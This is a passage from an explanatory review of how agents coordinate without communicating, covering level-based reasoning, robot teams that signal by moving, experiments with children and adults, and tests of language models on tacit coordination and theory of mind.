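Suppose a level-0 Bob decides whether to answer the door by tossing a coin. A level-1 Anne expects him to go with probability 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so she goes. A level-2 Bob expects this and waits. A level-3 Anne expects him to wait, so she goes. The pattern continues, with odd-level agents going and even-level agents waiting.

A level-1 agent and a level-2 agent therefore coordinate successfully. But two level-1 agents both get up, and two level-2 agents both wait. The level-2 agents are deadlocked even though neither is lazy, because each assumes that its partner reasons one level less deeply than it does.

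In some tasks, adding levels of reasoning doesn't change what the agents do. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two agents on a grid of nine cells. The agents earn 30 points in total if each steps onto a cell worth 15, but 40 if they meet on a cell worth 10, because meeting doubles their combined reward. A level-0 agent ignores the possibility of meeting and takes the 15. A level-1 agent expects its partner to do this, so it has no reason to go to the meeting cell and also takes the 15. The same happens at every higher finite level.

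Chandrasekaran and colleagues solve this by changing the bottom level. Some of their level-0 agents learn by trial and error, with the team's reward as feedback, so they can discover that meeting increases the reward. The effect was largest in a task where two agents must push a heavy box together. The original method scored 4.75 and the version with learning scored up to 76.51, compared with 85.18 for a plan computed centrally. They attribute the remaining gap to the agent's uncertainty about which kind of partner it had. When the agent was certain of the correct model, it behaved optimally.

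### What each further level adds

*Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) uses a simulated cooperative game to show what an agent can do at each level. A sender and a receiver each have a token in the middle of a nine-tile board. Only the sender knows which tile each token must end on, and it can communicate only by the path it takes to its own tile. The receiver then moves. If they fail, the receiver doesn't find out where its token should have gone.

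A level-0 sender treats the receiver as a device whose responses it must learn by trial. If a path made the receiver go to the wrong tile, the sender expects the same path to have the same result next time. A level-0 receiver instead concludes that the path means any tile except the one it tried. The two can misunderstand each other in this way for a long time.

A level-1 receiver reasons about why the sender chose a particular path. In one version of the game, senders prefer short paths that cross the receiver's target, so the receiver can rule out every tile the path missed as its target. It can also rule out tiles for which a shorter path would have been enough.

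A level-2 sender anticipates this reasoning and avoids ambiguous paths. Suppose it has to finish in the top left corner and the receiver's target is the top right corner. If the sender goes right, up and then left twice, the receiver may think the target is the middle tile on the right. If the sender goes up, right and then left twice, only the top right corner makes sense as the target. The table gives the average number of failed rounds before a pair had succeeded with every combination of targets.

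| | Level-0 receiver | Level-1 receiver | Level-2 receiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level-0 sender | 776.4 | 6.8 | 108.9 |
| Level-1 sender | 224.8 | 84.6 | 12.9 |
| Level-2 sender | 249.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first level, if the receiver has it. The second level removes the last few failures when the sender has it, but if the sender is level-0, giving the receiver the second level raises failures from about 7 to 109. These agents can fall back on simpler reasoning, but they first have to notice that their predictions are wrong. The near-perfect results also depend on both agents knowing what kind of path senders prefer. When senders simply preferred short paths, the best pair was a level-0 sender with a level-1 receiver, and it still failed 49 times.

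*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger dependence on the match between partners. The agents use the language model Llama 3.3 70B to choose actions, but the surrounding program fixes their level at 0, 1 or 2. In the simplest task, two agents start with the same choice, then choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds and score 5 points each time they choose differently. In the other tasks, they have to pass each other in a narrow grid or cook soup in a kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*.

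| Pair | A or B: points out of 75 | Narrow grid: steps, limit 30 | Kitchen: steps, limit 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 75 | 7 to 8 | 44 to 51 |
| Same level, or 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 to 100 |

Among agents that remember only the previous round, a level-0 agent switches after a failed round, a level-1 agent expects its partner to switch and so stays, and a level-2 agent expects its partner to stay and so switches. Agents at levels 0 and 2 therefore keep switching together, just as Anne and Bob keep getting up together.

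Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's level by checking which one would have best predicted the partner's past moves, then replies to that level. With partners at a fixed level, it scored between 70 and 75 points. But two copies that always replied to the level that had predicted best so far scored 0, because each kept adjusting to the other at the same time. Two copies that chose between the levels partly at random scored 68, so identical partners may need some randomness to act differently from each other.

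Matching levels mattered less when there were more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, and with the language model set to answer less predictably, mismatched pairs scored 41 to 66 points and matched pairs scored 47 to 74. An agent's exact level matters mainly when only one reply fits the partner's move and both partners choose consistently.

### Robot teams that signal by moving

*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) applies probabilistic reasoning to robots that must divide up tasks without communicating. Each robot knows where the tasks are and which sensors the others have. Some robots measure distances, and others measure only angles. A robot that measures distances can work out what an angle-only robot sees, but not the other way round.

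Each robot has a probability for every valid way of assigning robots to tasks. If a partner gets closer to a task, or heads towards it, assignments that give it that task become more likely. The robot then considers the same scene from its partners' positions:

1. At first order, it estimates where the others are going.
2. At second order, it estimates what they can tell about where it is going itself.
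3. At third order, it estimates what they believe about each other.

The robot chooses its next movement by minimising *free energy*, a score that is high when the robot is uncertain or its beliefs fit its observations badly. It therefore favours movements that should make the assignment clearer. Because it also considers what its partners can see, it may take an exaggerated path towards its task. Nebel's square robot also informs its partner by taking a detour, but that detour lets the partner rule out a destination by logic, while the exaggerated path only shifts the probabilities.

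Bramblett and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. In the zero-order baseline, robots choose tasks greedily without considering each other. In the first-order baseline, which comes from earlier work on active inference, they estimate where the others are going but not what the others can tell about them. There were three kinds of simulated mission:

| Mission | Robots | Goals or tasks | Random set-ups |
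| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone meets at one of several places | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 50 for each combination |
| Each robot goes to a different task | 2 to 5 | one per robot | 50 for each team size |
| The team completes a long list of tasks | 2 to 8 | 20 to 45 | 150 for each team size |

In the meeting task, a run succeeded if all the robots came within 1.5 metres of the same place within 150 steps, on a field 30 metres square with noisy sensors. Bramblett and colleagues chart the success rates without stating percentages. They report that higher-order reasoning succeeded more often in the first two missions and that its success rate fell little as the teams grew, while both baselines became much worse in the meeting task. On the long list of tasks, higher-order reasoning made hardly any difference for two robots, but with about four or more it clearly reduced duplicated work and the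 teams finished sooner.

They also ran the method on real wheeled robots in a space of 4 by 5.5 metres. In one run, three robots all chose the same one of two equally distant meeting places. In another, four robots each went to a different task. The robots' paths were visibly exaggerated in both cases. These were sample runs, with no success rate given, and the robots got their positions from a motion-capture system.

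The paper's proof that higher-order reasoning makes the robots' beliefs more reliable isn't convincing, because it assumes that errors in the other robots' observations average out. The robots don't communicate, so each has to reconstruct those observations from its own measurements, and one bad measurement affects all the reconstructions. The better results may come mostly from robots choosing movements that their partners can interpret.

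### Predicting a partner with other goals

The teams above all share a goal. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents with separate payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents that learned to predict their partner but gave its payoff no weight never reached mutual cooperation. When they gave their partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 and their own a weight of 0.4, they cooperated in 95% of rounds.

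Looking further ahead helped only if the agent expected its partner to respond. Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation from 47% to 95%. With a partner of its own kind, which responded only weakly, planning three rounds ahead slightly *reduced* mutual cooperation, from 20% to 14% of rounds. (In both comparisons, the partner's payoff had a weight of 0.3.)

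### Guarantees and estimates

A strong policy guarantees success only if the agents follow it. A probability can express how likely Bob is to do so, but planning with probabilities means accepting some failures. If Anne waits whenever she is 95% sure that Bob will follow the policy, and her estimate is right, she will miss one visitor in twenty on average.

That trade-off is reasonable for doors but poor for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a robot permanently blocking its partner's only way out. A designer can penalize such a mistake heavily, but then the decision depends on very small differences in probability. For the visitor with the medicine, Anne should wait if p is 0.995 and go if it is 0.98. She would need to watch Bob hundreds of times to tell these values apart, so a plan that doesn't depend on the estimate is safer if one exists.

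The two approaches also differ in how deeply they can nest beliefs. A finite set of linked worlds represents what Anne knows about what Bob knows to any depth, including common knowledge, so the planner can reason as deeply as the plan requires. An interactive POMDP represents nested beliefs only up to a fixed level. An agent at level 2 can't represent a partner that also reasons at level 2, which is why two of them can wait for each other at the door. But the logical planner relies on both partners reasoning perfectly at every depth, and a fixed level may describe a real partner better.

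Both methods can go wrong if they model the partner incorrectly. A planner that assumes a shared goal and true knowledge has no alternative if either is missing. A probabilistic planner can consider several kinds of partner and learn which one it has. In one of the tasks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested, the agent's belief gradually settled on the correct model, but that model was on its list from the start. Anne's list contained only a prompt Bob and a reluctant Bob, so no evidence could lead her to conclude that Bob was learning about her.

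An agent can also combine the methods. Anne could use the logical theory to list the plans that Bob would know will work, such as looking under the mat or ringing the neighbour's bell, and then use what he has done before to estimate the probability that he will choose each one.

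## Experiments with children and adults

Anne's predictions about Bob depend on how deeply he reasons about her. Experiments can test how deeply people reason, but only if the task separates nested reasoning from simpler habits. Two friends who meet at the same café every week may each have worked out what the other expects, or they may just go where they met last time.

### Six-year-olds and the wrong box

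Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015), in *I Know You Don't Know I Know*, gave 52 pairs of six-year-olds four boxes of gummy bears. A box released its gummy bears only if both children put their ball into it. The children couldn't talk or see each other choose. Pictures showed four gummy bears on one box and two on each of the others. In training, both children in each pair had twice chosen the box with the most gummy bears.

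Before the first child chose, the experimenter said that he had mixed up the pictures and that the four gummy bears were really in a different box. The second child was outside and, as far as the first child knew, had not heard this. The first child could choose the box with the most sweets or the marked box, where the second child would probably go.

In fact, the second child had watched the announcement on a monitor, which went dark before the first child chose. Both children knew where the four gummy bears were, but the first didn't know that the second knew. To choose the marked box, the second child had to think "she thinks that I think the sweets are there". A second child who thought only "she knows where they are", or who ignored the partner, would choose the other box.

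In a control condition, each child had two balls and could open any box alone. The table gives the share of children who chose the marked box.

| | False belief the child has to consider | Partners have to match | Child chooses alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First child | The partner's belief about the sweets | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Second child | The partner's belief about the child's own belief | 46.2% | 19.2% |

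(Grueneisen and colleagues print 55.7% for the first figure, but no whole number of children out of 26 gives that percentage. The effect size they report fits 15 children, or 57.7%.)

The reward doesn't explain why the children chose the marked box, since two children who both ignored beliefs would have met at the box with four gummy bears, while two who reasoned correctly met at the marked box, which held two. A pair got nothing if only one child reasoned about beliefs. If partners chose independently and everyone who avoided the marked box went to the one with four, only about half the pairs would have chosen the same box.

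The control condition rules out a simple habit of choosing the picture with the most sweets. The children could still have learned a narrower habit, "when we have to match, we meet at the picture with the most sweets", which had worked twice in training and doesn't apply to a child choosing alone. In another experiment by the same researchers, five- and eight-year-olds did coordinate in a similar way, favouring the one option that stood out when they had to match a partner and avoiding it when they didn't.

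The children's explanations are better evidence of reasoning about beliefs. Of the 13 first children who chose the marked box and explained why, nine mentioned their partner. Among the second children, five of 11 did, and all five referred to the partner's beliefs. An experimenter had helped the second children by telling them that their partner didn't know they were watching and would probably choose the box she expected *them* to choose, but they still had to work out which box that was.

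Without such help, younger children rarely manage this. In *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, 32 of 42 five-year-olds passed a test about another person's false belief, but only 5 of 41 passed one about a false belief about a belief. In a competitive computer game that Grueneisen and colleagues cite, even nine- and ten-year-olds reliably managed only the first level of this reasoning.

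A planner that represents only knowledge would also fail the box task, because the first child is wrongly certain that the partner missed the announcement.

### What adults do with deeper nesting

Adults find statements with more than two or three levels of nesting hard to follow, and common knowledge would require infinitely many levels. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people avoid this difficulty by noticing that an event is public. In one of their stories, Edward and his neighbour Sally see a car crash right in front of them. In another version, a roommate tells Sally about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. Participants rated how confident they were in statements about what Edward and Sally knew about each other's knowledge.

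In the stories where both characters saw the event together, participants were on average 87.7% confident that the characters knew about it. For nested statements about what each character knew the other knew, average confidence was 76.2% at two levels of nesting, 74.1% at four and 72.5% at six. If people had worked through each chain step by step, their confidence should have dropped sharply between two levels and six. They could give the same answers by following the rule that if two people see something together, every such nested statement is true. This rule is valid, and it resembles the way a few linked possible worlds can represent common knowledge without an endless list of nested statements.

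However, people also applied it where it didn't hold. In a second study, participants watched videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill while hidden from each other. Participants were 30% to 36% confident in nested statements, which nothing in the videos supported. Some of this confidence may come from a reluctance to use the bottom of the scale, as De Freitas and colleagues note about a similar result in their first study.

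These are judgments about characters in a story. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas and colleagues, 2014), participants themselves decided whether to take a risk. More of them attempted risky coordination when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger informed both or each found out privately. But people might respond to public announcements without reasoning about anyone's knowledge, just as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without reasoning about each other.

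A planner that assumes its partner reasons perfectly is therefore safer after a public event, when the partner can reach the right conclusion by a shortcut. If the plan relies on a long chain of private messages, the partner may lose track of who knows what, or act as if everything were public.

### Asking what both would agree to

In *Virtual bargaining*, Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed that people coordinate by each working out what they would agree to do if they could talk, and then doing their part. Suppose somebody knocks while Anne is standing next to the door and Bob is upstairs. Both can see they would have agreed that Anne should answer, so she goes and Bob stays. Neither has to consider what the other expects them to expect, because both are working out the same agreement.

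If several agreements would be equally good, an imagined negotiation doesn't settle which one to follow. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, studied this problem with a game in which exactly one of two players should press a button. The players chose at the same time, couldn't communicate, and stayed together for 30 rounds. In the simpler of two experiments, the points were:

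- 7 for the player who pressed and 3 for the other, if only one pressed
- 1 each if neither pressed
- −1 each if both pressed

One player was red and the other blue, and both saw a coloured die before each round. They could tacitly agree that the player whose colour came up would press, or that the other player would. They could also ignore the die and alternate.

In the first experiment, where the die could also show yellow, participants pressed about 72% of the time when it showed their own colour, 58% when it showed yellow and 45% when it showed their partner's colour. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last, compared with the 50% expected if each player decided by tossing a coin.

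To model this, Le Pargneux and colleagues kept a running score for each kind of round, such as blue rounds or odd-numbered rounds. The score goes up by 1 when the partner presses in that kind of round and down by 1 when the partner doesn't. The attraction of pressing is

U = −(w_colour × score for this colour) − (w_order × score for odd or even rounds),

where the weights w differ from person to person. The probability of pressing is 1/(1 + e^(−U)). For example, suppose Anne attends only to colour, with a weight of 0.5. If Bob has pressed in four of five blue rounds, the score for blue is 3, so U is −1.5 and she presses in the next blue round with probability 0.18. If he has pressed in only one of four red rounds, the score for red is −2 and she presses in the next red round with probability 0.73.

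The table shows how often simulated choices from several models matched the real ones.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit agreement | 67.0% | 73.6% |
| Learning whether pressing pays | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Repeating one's last choice | 60.2% | 54.3% |
| Choosing at random | 50.0% | 50.0% |

This is weaker support for virtual bargaining than it seems, because the formula doesn't represent a negotiation. It describes a player who notices when the partner tends to press and avoids pressing then. The rival learning model doesn't use colours or round numbers, so it can't capture such patterns, and that alone may explain the difference in fit. The researchers also measured the matches on the same choices they had used to set each person's weights. They hadn't yet compared their model with level-based models of reasoning.

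No single model best described every participant. By the measure that penalises extra parameters most heavily, the agreement model best described 24 of the 118 participants in the first experiment, fewer than simple learning (30) or random choice (26). It did better in the second experiment, where it best described 44 of 126.

Learning doesn't explain why players favoured their own colour, since the opposite rule would have worked equally well. They may have imagined an agreement, or their own colour may simply have stood out to them. In either case, the game doesn't require beliefs about beliefs. The players also don't fully share a goal, because each earns more by being the one who presses.

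Partners can coordinate on the best outcome without understanding each other. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two learners who repeatedly choose between hunting a stag, which gives a reward only if both choose it, and a hare, which always gives one. They don't know the rewards and have no model of their partner. They become more likely to repeat choices that have brought high rewards. When the stag was worth four times as much as the hare, fast learners settled on it in about half of the runs and slow learners in about 90%, because slow learners tried both options for longer.

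### When the old solution is no longer the best

*The trade-off between rule-based thinking and mutual benefit in tacit coordination* (Le Pargneux, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered game in which partners could rely on solutions that had worked before or look for the one that would now bring the greatest mutual benefit. The 252 participants made 22,680 choices in real time, with money at stake.

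The researchers' model has one component for each. The model as a whole is based on virtual bargaining and *inverse joint planning*, inferring from a partner's behaviour which shared plan they are following. The combined model described the choices better than the alternatives did, and its simulations reproduced the key differences between conditions. The published one-page summary doesn't give the size of the advantage.

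*Balancing precedent and mutual benefit in human coordination* reports two preregistered experiments with 510 people and 30,420 choices, in which established solutions gradually became less efficient. People weighed the reliability of the old solution against what they could gain from a new one. Habit explains part of this behavior, and neither following precedent nor seeking mutual benefit requires many levels of reasoning about each other's beliefs. People can repeat an earlier solution without considering what their partner believes, and they can look for the greatest mutual benefit by evaluating the options for both people at once.

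The planners mostly ignore precedent, and even conservative agents remember moves only within one task. A new route is better only if both partners take it, but a planner that minimises the number of steps will switch as soon as the new route is one step shorter, while a human partner may still be following the old one.

### Seeing the partner move

People who can see each other can also coordinate by having one wait and follow the other. In *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies*, Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023) placed two players on opposite sides of a transparent touchscreen, where each touched a red or a blue target. The players had learned to prefer different colours. If both chose the same colour, the player who preferred it got 4 units of reward and the other got 3. If each chose their own preferred colour, they got 2 each. The researchers didn't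 explain these rules to the players.

Of 19 human pairs, ten alternated between the colours, five mostly stayed with one colour, and four failed to coordinate. Alternating didn't earn a pair more than staying with one colour would have, but it divided the reward equally.

None of the nine monkey pairs took turns at first. Five pairs settled on one colour, always the faster monkey's favourite. The slower monkey could coordinate just by accepting its partner's choice. To test whether monkeys could follow a partner who changed colour, Moeller and colleagues paired two of them with a person who switched about every 20 trials. Both monkeys learned to wait and follow. When a barrier hid the person's hand but not the face, they went back to choosing their own colour, so they had been relying on seeing the hand move.

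When these two monkeys played each other again, they took turns in some sessions, with the faster one getting its favourite colour each time. In human pairs, players started a switch away from their own colour as often as a switch towards it, so a contest of speed doesn't explain their turn-taking. But a rule such as "you've had your turn, now it's mine" would explain it without any nested beliefs. Fourteen of the 20 people who took turns understood the payoffs, compared with one of the other 18, but this doesn't show that they were reasoning about each other's beliefs.

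In a game with more freedom of movement, pairs who could see each other collected targets either alone or together. *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making* describes a model that predicted 87% of their decisions from the length of the possible paths, cues in the partners' movements and their recent choices. The model did not use players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. According to the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (2025), the 58 pairs settled into cooperating, competing or mixing the two. Many of the faster or more skilled players cooperated even though they could have earned more by competing.

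Even a strong policy can fail if the partner departs from it. People who can't tell what their partner is doing may choose actions that work reasonably well whatever the partner does. De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues describe earlier movement experiments in which players did this.

In the planners, each move is instantaneous, so its speed carries no information. People can respond to a movement before it is finished, so a robot's partner may take its hesitation as a signal to go first, even if the robot's designer didn't intend one.

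### Who steps in first

Experiments on helping are the most relevant to the question of lazy and eager agents. *Young children show the bystander effect in helping situations* (Plötner, Over and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 60 five-year-olds in which an experimenter spilled coloured water and could not reach the paper towels. When a child was alone with her, 19 of 20 brought the towels within 90 seconds. When two other children were present and free to help, only 11 of 20 did. When the other two were visible but stuck behind a barrier, 19 of 20 did.

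The barrier rules out shyness about acting in front of others as an explanation. The children also behave like a lazy agent, which leaves the work to others but does it when nobody else can. This doesn't require deep reasoning, though, because a child only has to notice that someone else could help. Few children of this age pass tests of second-order belief.

Adults do seem to use nested knowledge when deciding whether to help. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016) reports three experiments in which a fictional person needed at least one volunteer from a group of two or five. Participants had different information about who knew this. With two potential helpers, John and Michael, the reasoning goes like this:

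1. John knows that help is needed and thinks Michael doesn't. John helps.
2. John knows that Michael knows, but thinks Michael believes John doesn't. Michael should feel that he has to help, so John waits.
3. John knows that Michael knows that John knows, but thinks Michael believes that John takes him to be unaware. Michael should expect John to help and wait, so John helps.

Participants' willingness to help alternately rose and fell in this way as the levels of nested knowledge increased. A rule that divides responsibility by the number of helpers would predict no such pattern, since that number stays the same. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that nested knowledge changes what adults do. However, participants were given the nested information, so the result doesn't show that they would work it out for themselves.

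Too many people can also volunteer. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* points out that a second volunteer is wasteful if one is enough, and finds that people who are close to each other can volunteer too much. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* argues that differences between people can help, perhaps because they make it more obvious who should act.

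None of these experiments directly tests the distinction between lazy and eager agents. A volunteer has to give something up, so a person who waits may just want to avoid that. But a lazy agent in the theory leaves the action to its partner even if both would benefit equally whoever performs it. The bystanders in the spilled-water experiment had been told not to help, so that experiment can't show whether several undecided children would all have kept waiting.

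A direct test would need a shared reward that doesn't depend on who acts. The chess piece on five cells would work if both players knew that moving it to either end earns the reward. Two lazy people would leave it in the middle, two naively eager people might push it back and forth, and two optimally eager people would move it to one end in two moves.

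## Tests of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can often answer questions about what the people in a story know. Researchers call this ability *literal* theory of mind. To coordinate implicitly, a model also needs *functional* theory of mind, the ability to choose an action that fits what its partner knows. A model's training data probably includes many versions of the story about Sally and the marble, so the model may correctly answer that Sally will look in the basket but still fail to tell a partner that something has moved.

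### Choices that stand out

Partners can sometimes coordinate without considering each other's knowledge. Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. A choice that stands out to both players for reasons other than its payoff is called a *Schelling point*, or focal point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

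In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions of this kind from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The researchers measured the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If six of ten players choose one option and four choose another, that probability is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 47%.

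When told to coordinate, the seven models in the main analysis did no worse than people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. There, people relied more on cultural associations, while the models favoured options that were central in some way. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

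More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose whichever option came first in the shuffled list. Models from the same family matched more often because they gave less varied answers. Two copies of one model can therefore agree just because they share associations and habits, without either reasoning about what information the other has.

### Who knows whose profession

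*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) presents a word game in which shared associations are not enough to win. Two copies of the same model each get a profession and the same four words in random order. They can't communicate, and they win only if they choose the same word. In one of the ten scenarios, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", and the best choice depends on who knows whose profession.

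| Condition | What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | Each knows both professions | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows both, the surgeon only its own | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to consider tailoring |
| Zero knowledge | Each knows only its own | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Players can get all three answers by using only the professions that both of them know. In the asymmetric condition, the tailor therefore has to ignore its own profession, just as a robot with a private destination has to ignore that destination when it plans from its partner's perspective.

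A model can succeed in the symmetric condition by association alone, because "stitches" is the word that fits both professions in its instructions. The surgeon in the asymmetric condition can also succeed by choosing the word closest to its own profession. Only the tailor has to reason about what its partner doesn't know. Good results in all three conditions are therefore much better evidence of reasoning about knowledge than good results in one.

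Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite
- Gemma 3 in four sizes (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B)
- Gemma 4 in four sizes (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B)
- Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B

The experiment used three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a word, the second asked the model to think step by step, and the third asked it to think about what its partner would do, given what each knew about the other. Each model played 90 games, ten for every combination of condition and prompt. The table shows how often pairs matched on the expected word.

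| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | Nearly 100% with every prompt | Below 50% |
| Asymmetric | Nearly 100% with every prompt | About 20% to 30% |
| Zero knowledge | Struggled without the third prompt | 10% to 30% with the third prompt, almost never with the others |

Two players choosing at random would pick the same word in one game in four, but would both pick the expected word in only one in 16. Most models therefore did better than chance in the asymmetric condition. When they failed in that condition, it was usually because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches".

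Asking models to reason tended to reduce matches on unexpected words and sometimes increased matches on the expected word. For weaker models, it mostly removed lucky matches without increasing successful coordination.

To grade the reasoning, Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign each written explanation to the highest of four levels it reached:

1. It considers only the words, or chooses at random.
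2. It predicts what the partner will do, without mentioning the partner's thoughts.
3. It considers what the partner knows or thinks.
4. It considers what the partner knows or thinks about the player's own thoughts.

The grader also checked whether the reasoning fit the instructions. A model playing the tailor in the asymmetric condition would reach the third level but fail this check if it wrote that the surgeon knew its profession. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently reasoned in a way that fit the instructions and led to the expected word. In failed asymmetric games, models most often misrepresented the partner's knowledge or ignored information about it. With zero knowledge, models mostly chose their own profession's word as if it would be obvious to anybody. In some explanations, models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose a bad word.

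The model that did the grading had also written the scenarios and was the best player. Rocca and colleagues didn't measure how well its grades agreed with human ones, and they had no human players to compare with the models.

The expected words are open to dispute too. In the zero-knowledge condition, a tailor who sees "scalpel" in the list might guess that its partner works in medicine and choose "stitches". If the surgeon reasons the same way from "fabric", they win, but the researchers count this as an accidental match. In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon's prompt leaves out whether the tailor knows about the surgeon's ignorance. A surgeon who thinks the tailor might not know has some reason to choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues describe who knows what as common knowledge, but this prompt doesn't establish that.

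### Acting on a partner's knowledge

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as agents in a shared simulated house, where they move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the tasks, agents can message only certain partners.

A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, creates the tasks:

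1. It writes a formal goal that combines physical conditions with nested knowledge, such as "agent A knows that agent B knows that the bowl is on the table".
2. It turns the goal into a general description for everyone and private facts for each agent. A private fact may identify the right cabinet, but it may not tell the agent whom to inform.
3. A program checks that the knowledge in the goal has the requested depth, from one to three levels, and a planner checks that the task is solvable.
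4. Two language models score the task on eight criteria, including whether every agent is necessary.
5. Agents try the task with all the private facts made public. If they fail, the task is too hard for other reasons, and the coding agent has to revise it.

Of the 300 tasks, 112 have one level of knowledge, 79 have two and 109 have three. Half of the 300 also give agents private side goals. Juneja and colleagues examined 50 tasks by hand and found that in 49 of them the outermost agent, A in the example, could not see the relevant fact for itself. In 16 of those 49, one direct message was enough to inform that agent.

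The depth of nested knowledge doesn't directly determine how hard a task is to complete, because a run succeeds once the physical conditions are true, whatever the agents know. The nested knowledge is only used in the questions each agent answers at the end, such as whether another agent thinks the fridge is open. A task with three levels may therefore require fewer than three levels of reasoning to get the bowl onto the table.

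Agents had twice as many turns and messages as in the run with public facts. The table gives averages over three runs per task, and the percentages are based on 40 tasks from each set.

| Model | Standard tasks: acted successfully | Standard tasks: answered correctly | Hard tasks: acted successfully | Hard tasks: answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
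| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

For the last three models, missing runs count as failures. Private side goals don't explain the low scores on the hard tasks. On hard tasks with only a shared goal, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 7.6% of runs, compared with 53.0% on the standard tasks. Juneja and colleagues also report that the models were unreliable at every depth, though they chart success by depth without stating percentages.

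The paper's main conclusion is that models can state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. Results on the hard tasks support this, but results on the standard tasks don't, where only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini answered questions better than they acted. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because one wrong move can ruin a whole task, while a question needs only one answer.

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model solved any hard task in all three runs. That result is almost inevitable with success rates this low. If every run had an independent 8.3% chance of success, which was DeepSeek's rate, a model would solve about one task in 1,700 in all three runs. The low rates also result partly from how the tasks were chosen, because the researchers kept only tasks that a target model had failed with private information and solved with public information. For the hard set,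 90% of the examples the coding agent worked from were also tasks that current models had failed.

In one failed task, each agent could send only one message, and only the first agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43. While the first agent spent the first 15 turns on other work, the second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent the third agent there with the frame. By the time the first agent shared the right number, it was too late to correct the mistake. The first agent hadn't considered what its partners would do without that information.

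Juneja and colleagues classified 37 of 40 sampled failures as breakdowns of this general kind, including messages to unreachable partners and requests to work in a room the partner couldn't enter. When they let the private facts include instructions, such as whom to ask and whom to tell, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. This suggests that working out how to coordinate was much of the difficulty.

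The planner that checks the tasks doesn't provide a standard for judging the models, because it uses every agent's private facts and plans for all of them. It therefore finds an ordinary plan, as defined earlier, which may have an agent choose the right cabinet without any way of knowing that it is right. The run with public facts doesn't rule this out either. Some tasks may therefore have no implicitly coordinated plan, and failing them would not show that a model reasoned badly. A planner that uses dynamic epistemic logic and shifts perspective could identify these tasks, but neither Juneja and colleagues nor Rocca and colleagues compare language models with one.

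### Coding agents that can talk

Models that can discuss their work freely don't have to rely on implicit coordination. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much talking helps. In each of 652 tasks, two copies of a model each had to add a new feature to the same software library. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes and tested both features. For comparison, a single agent had to add both features.

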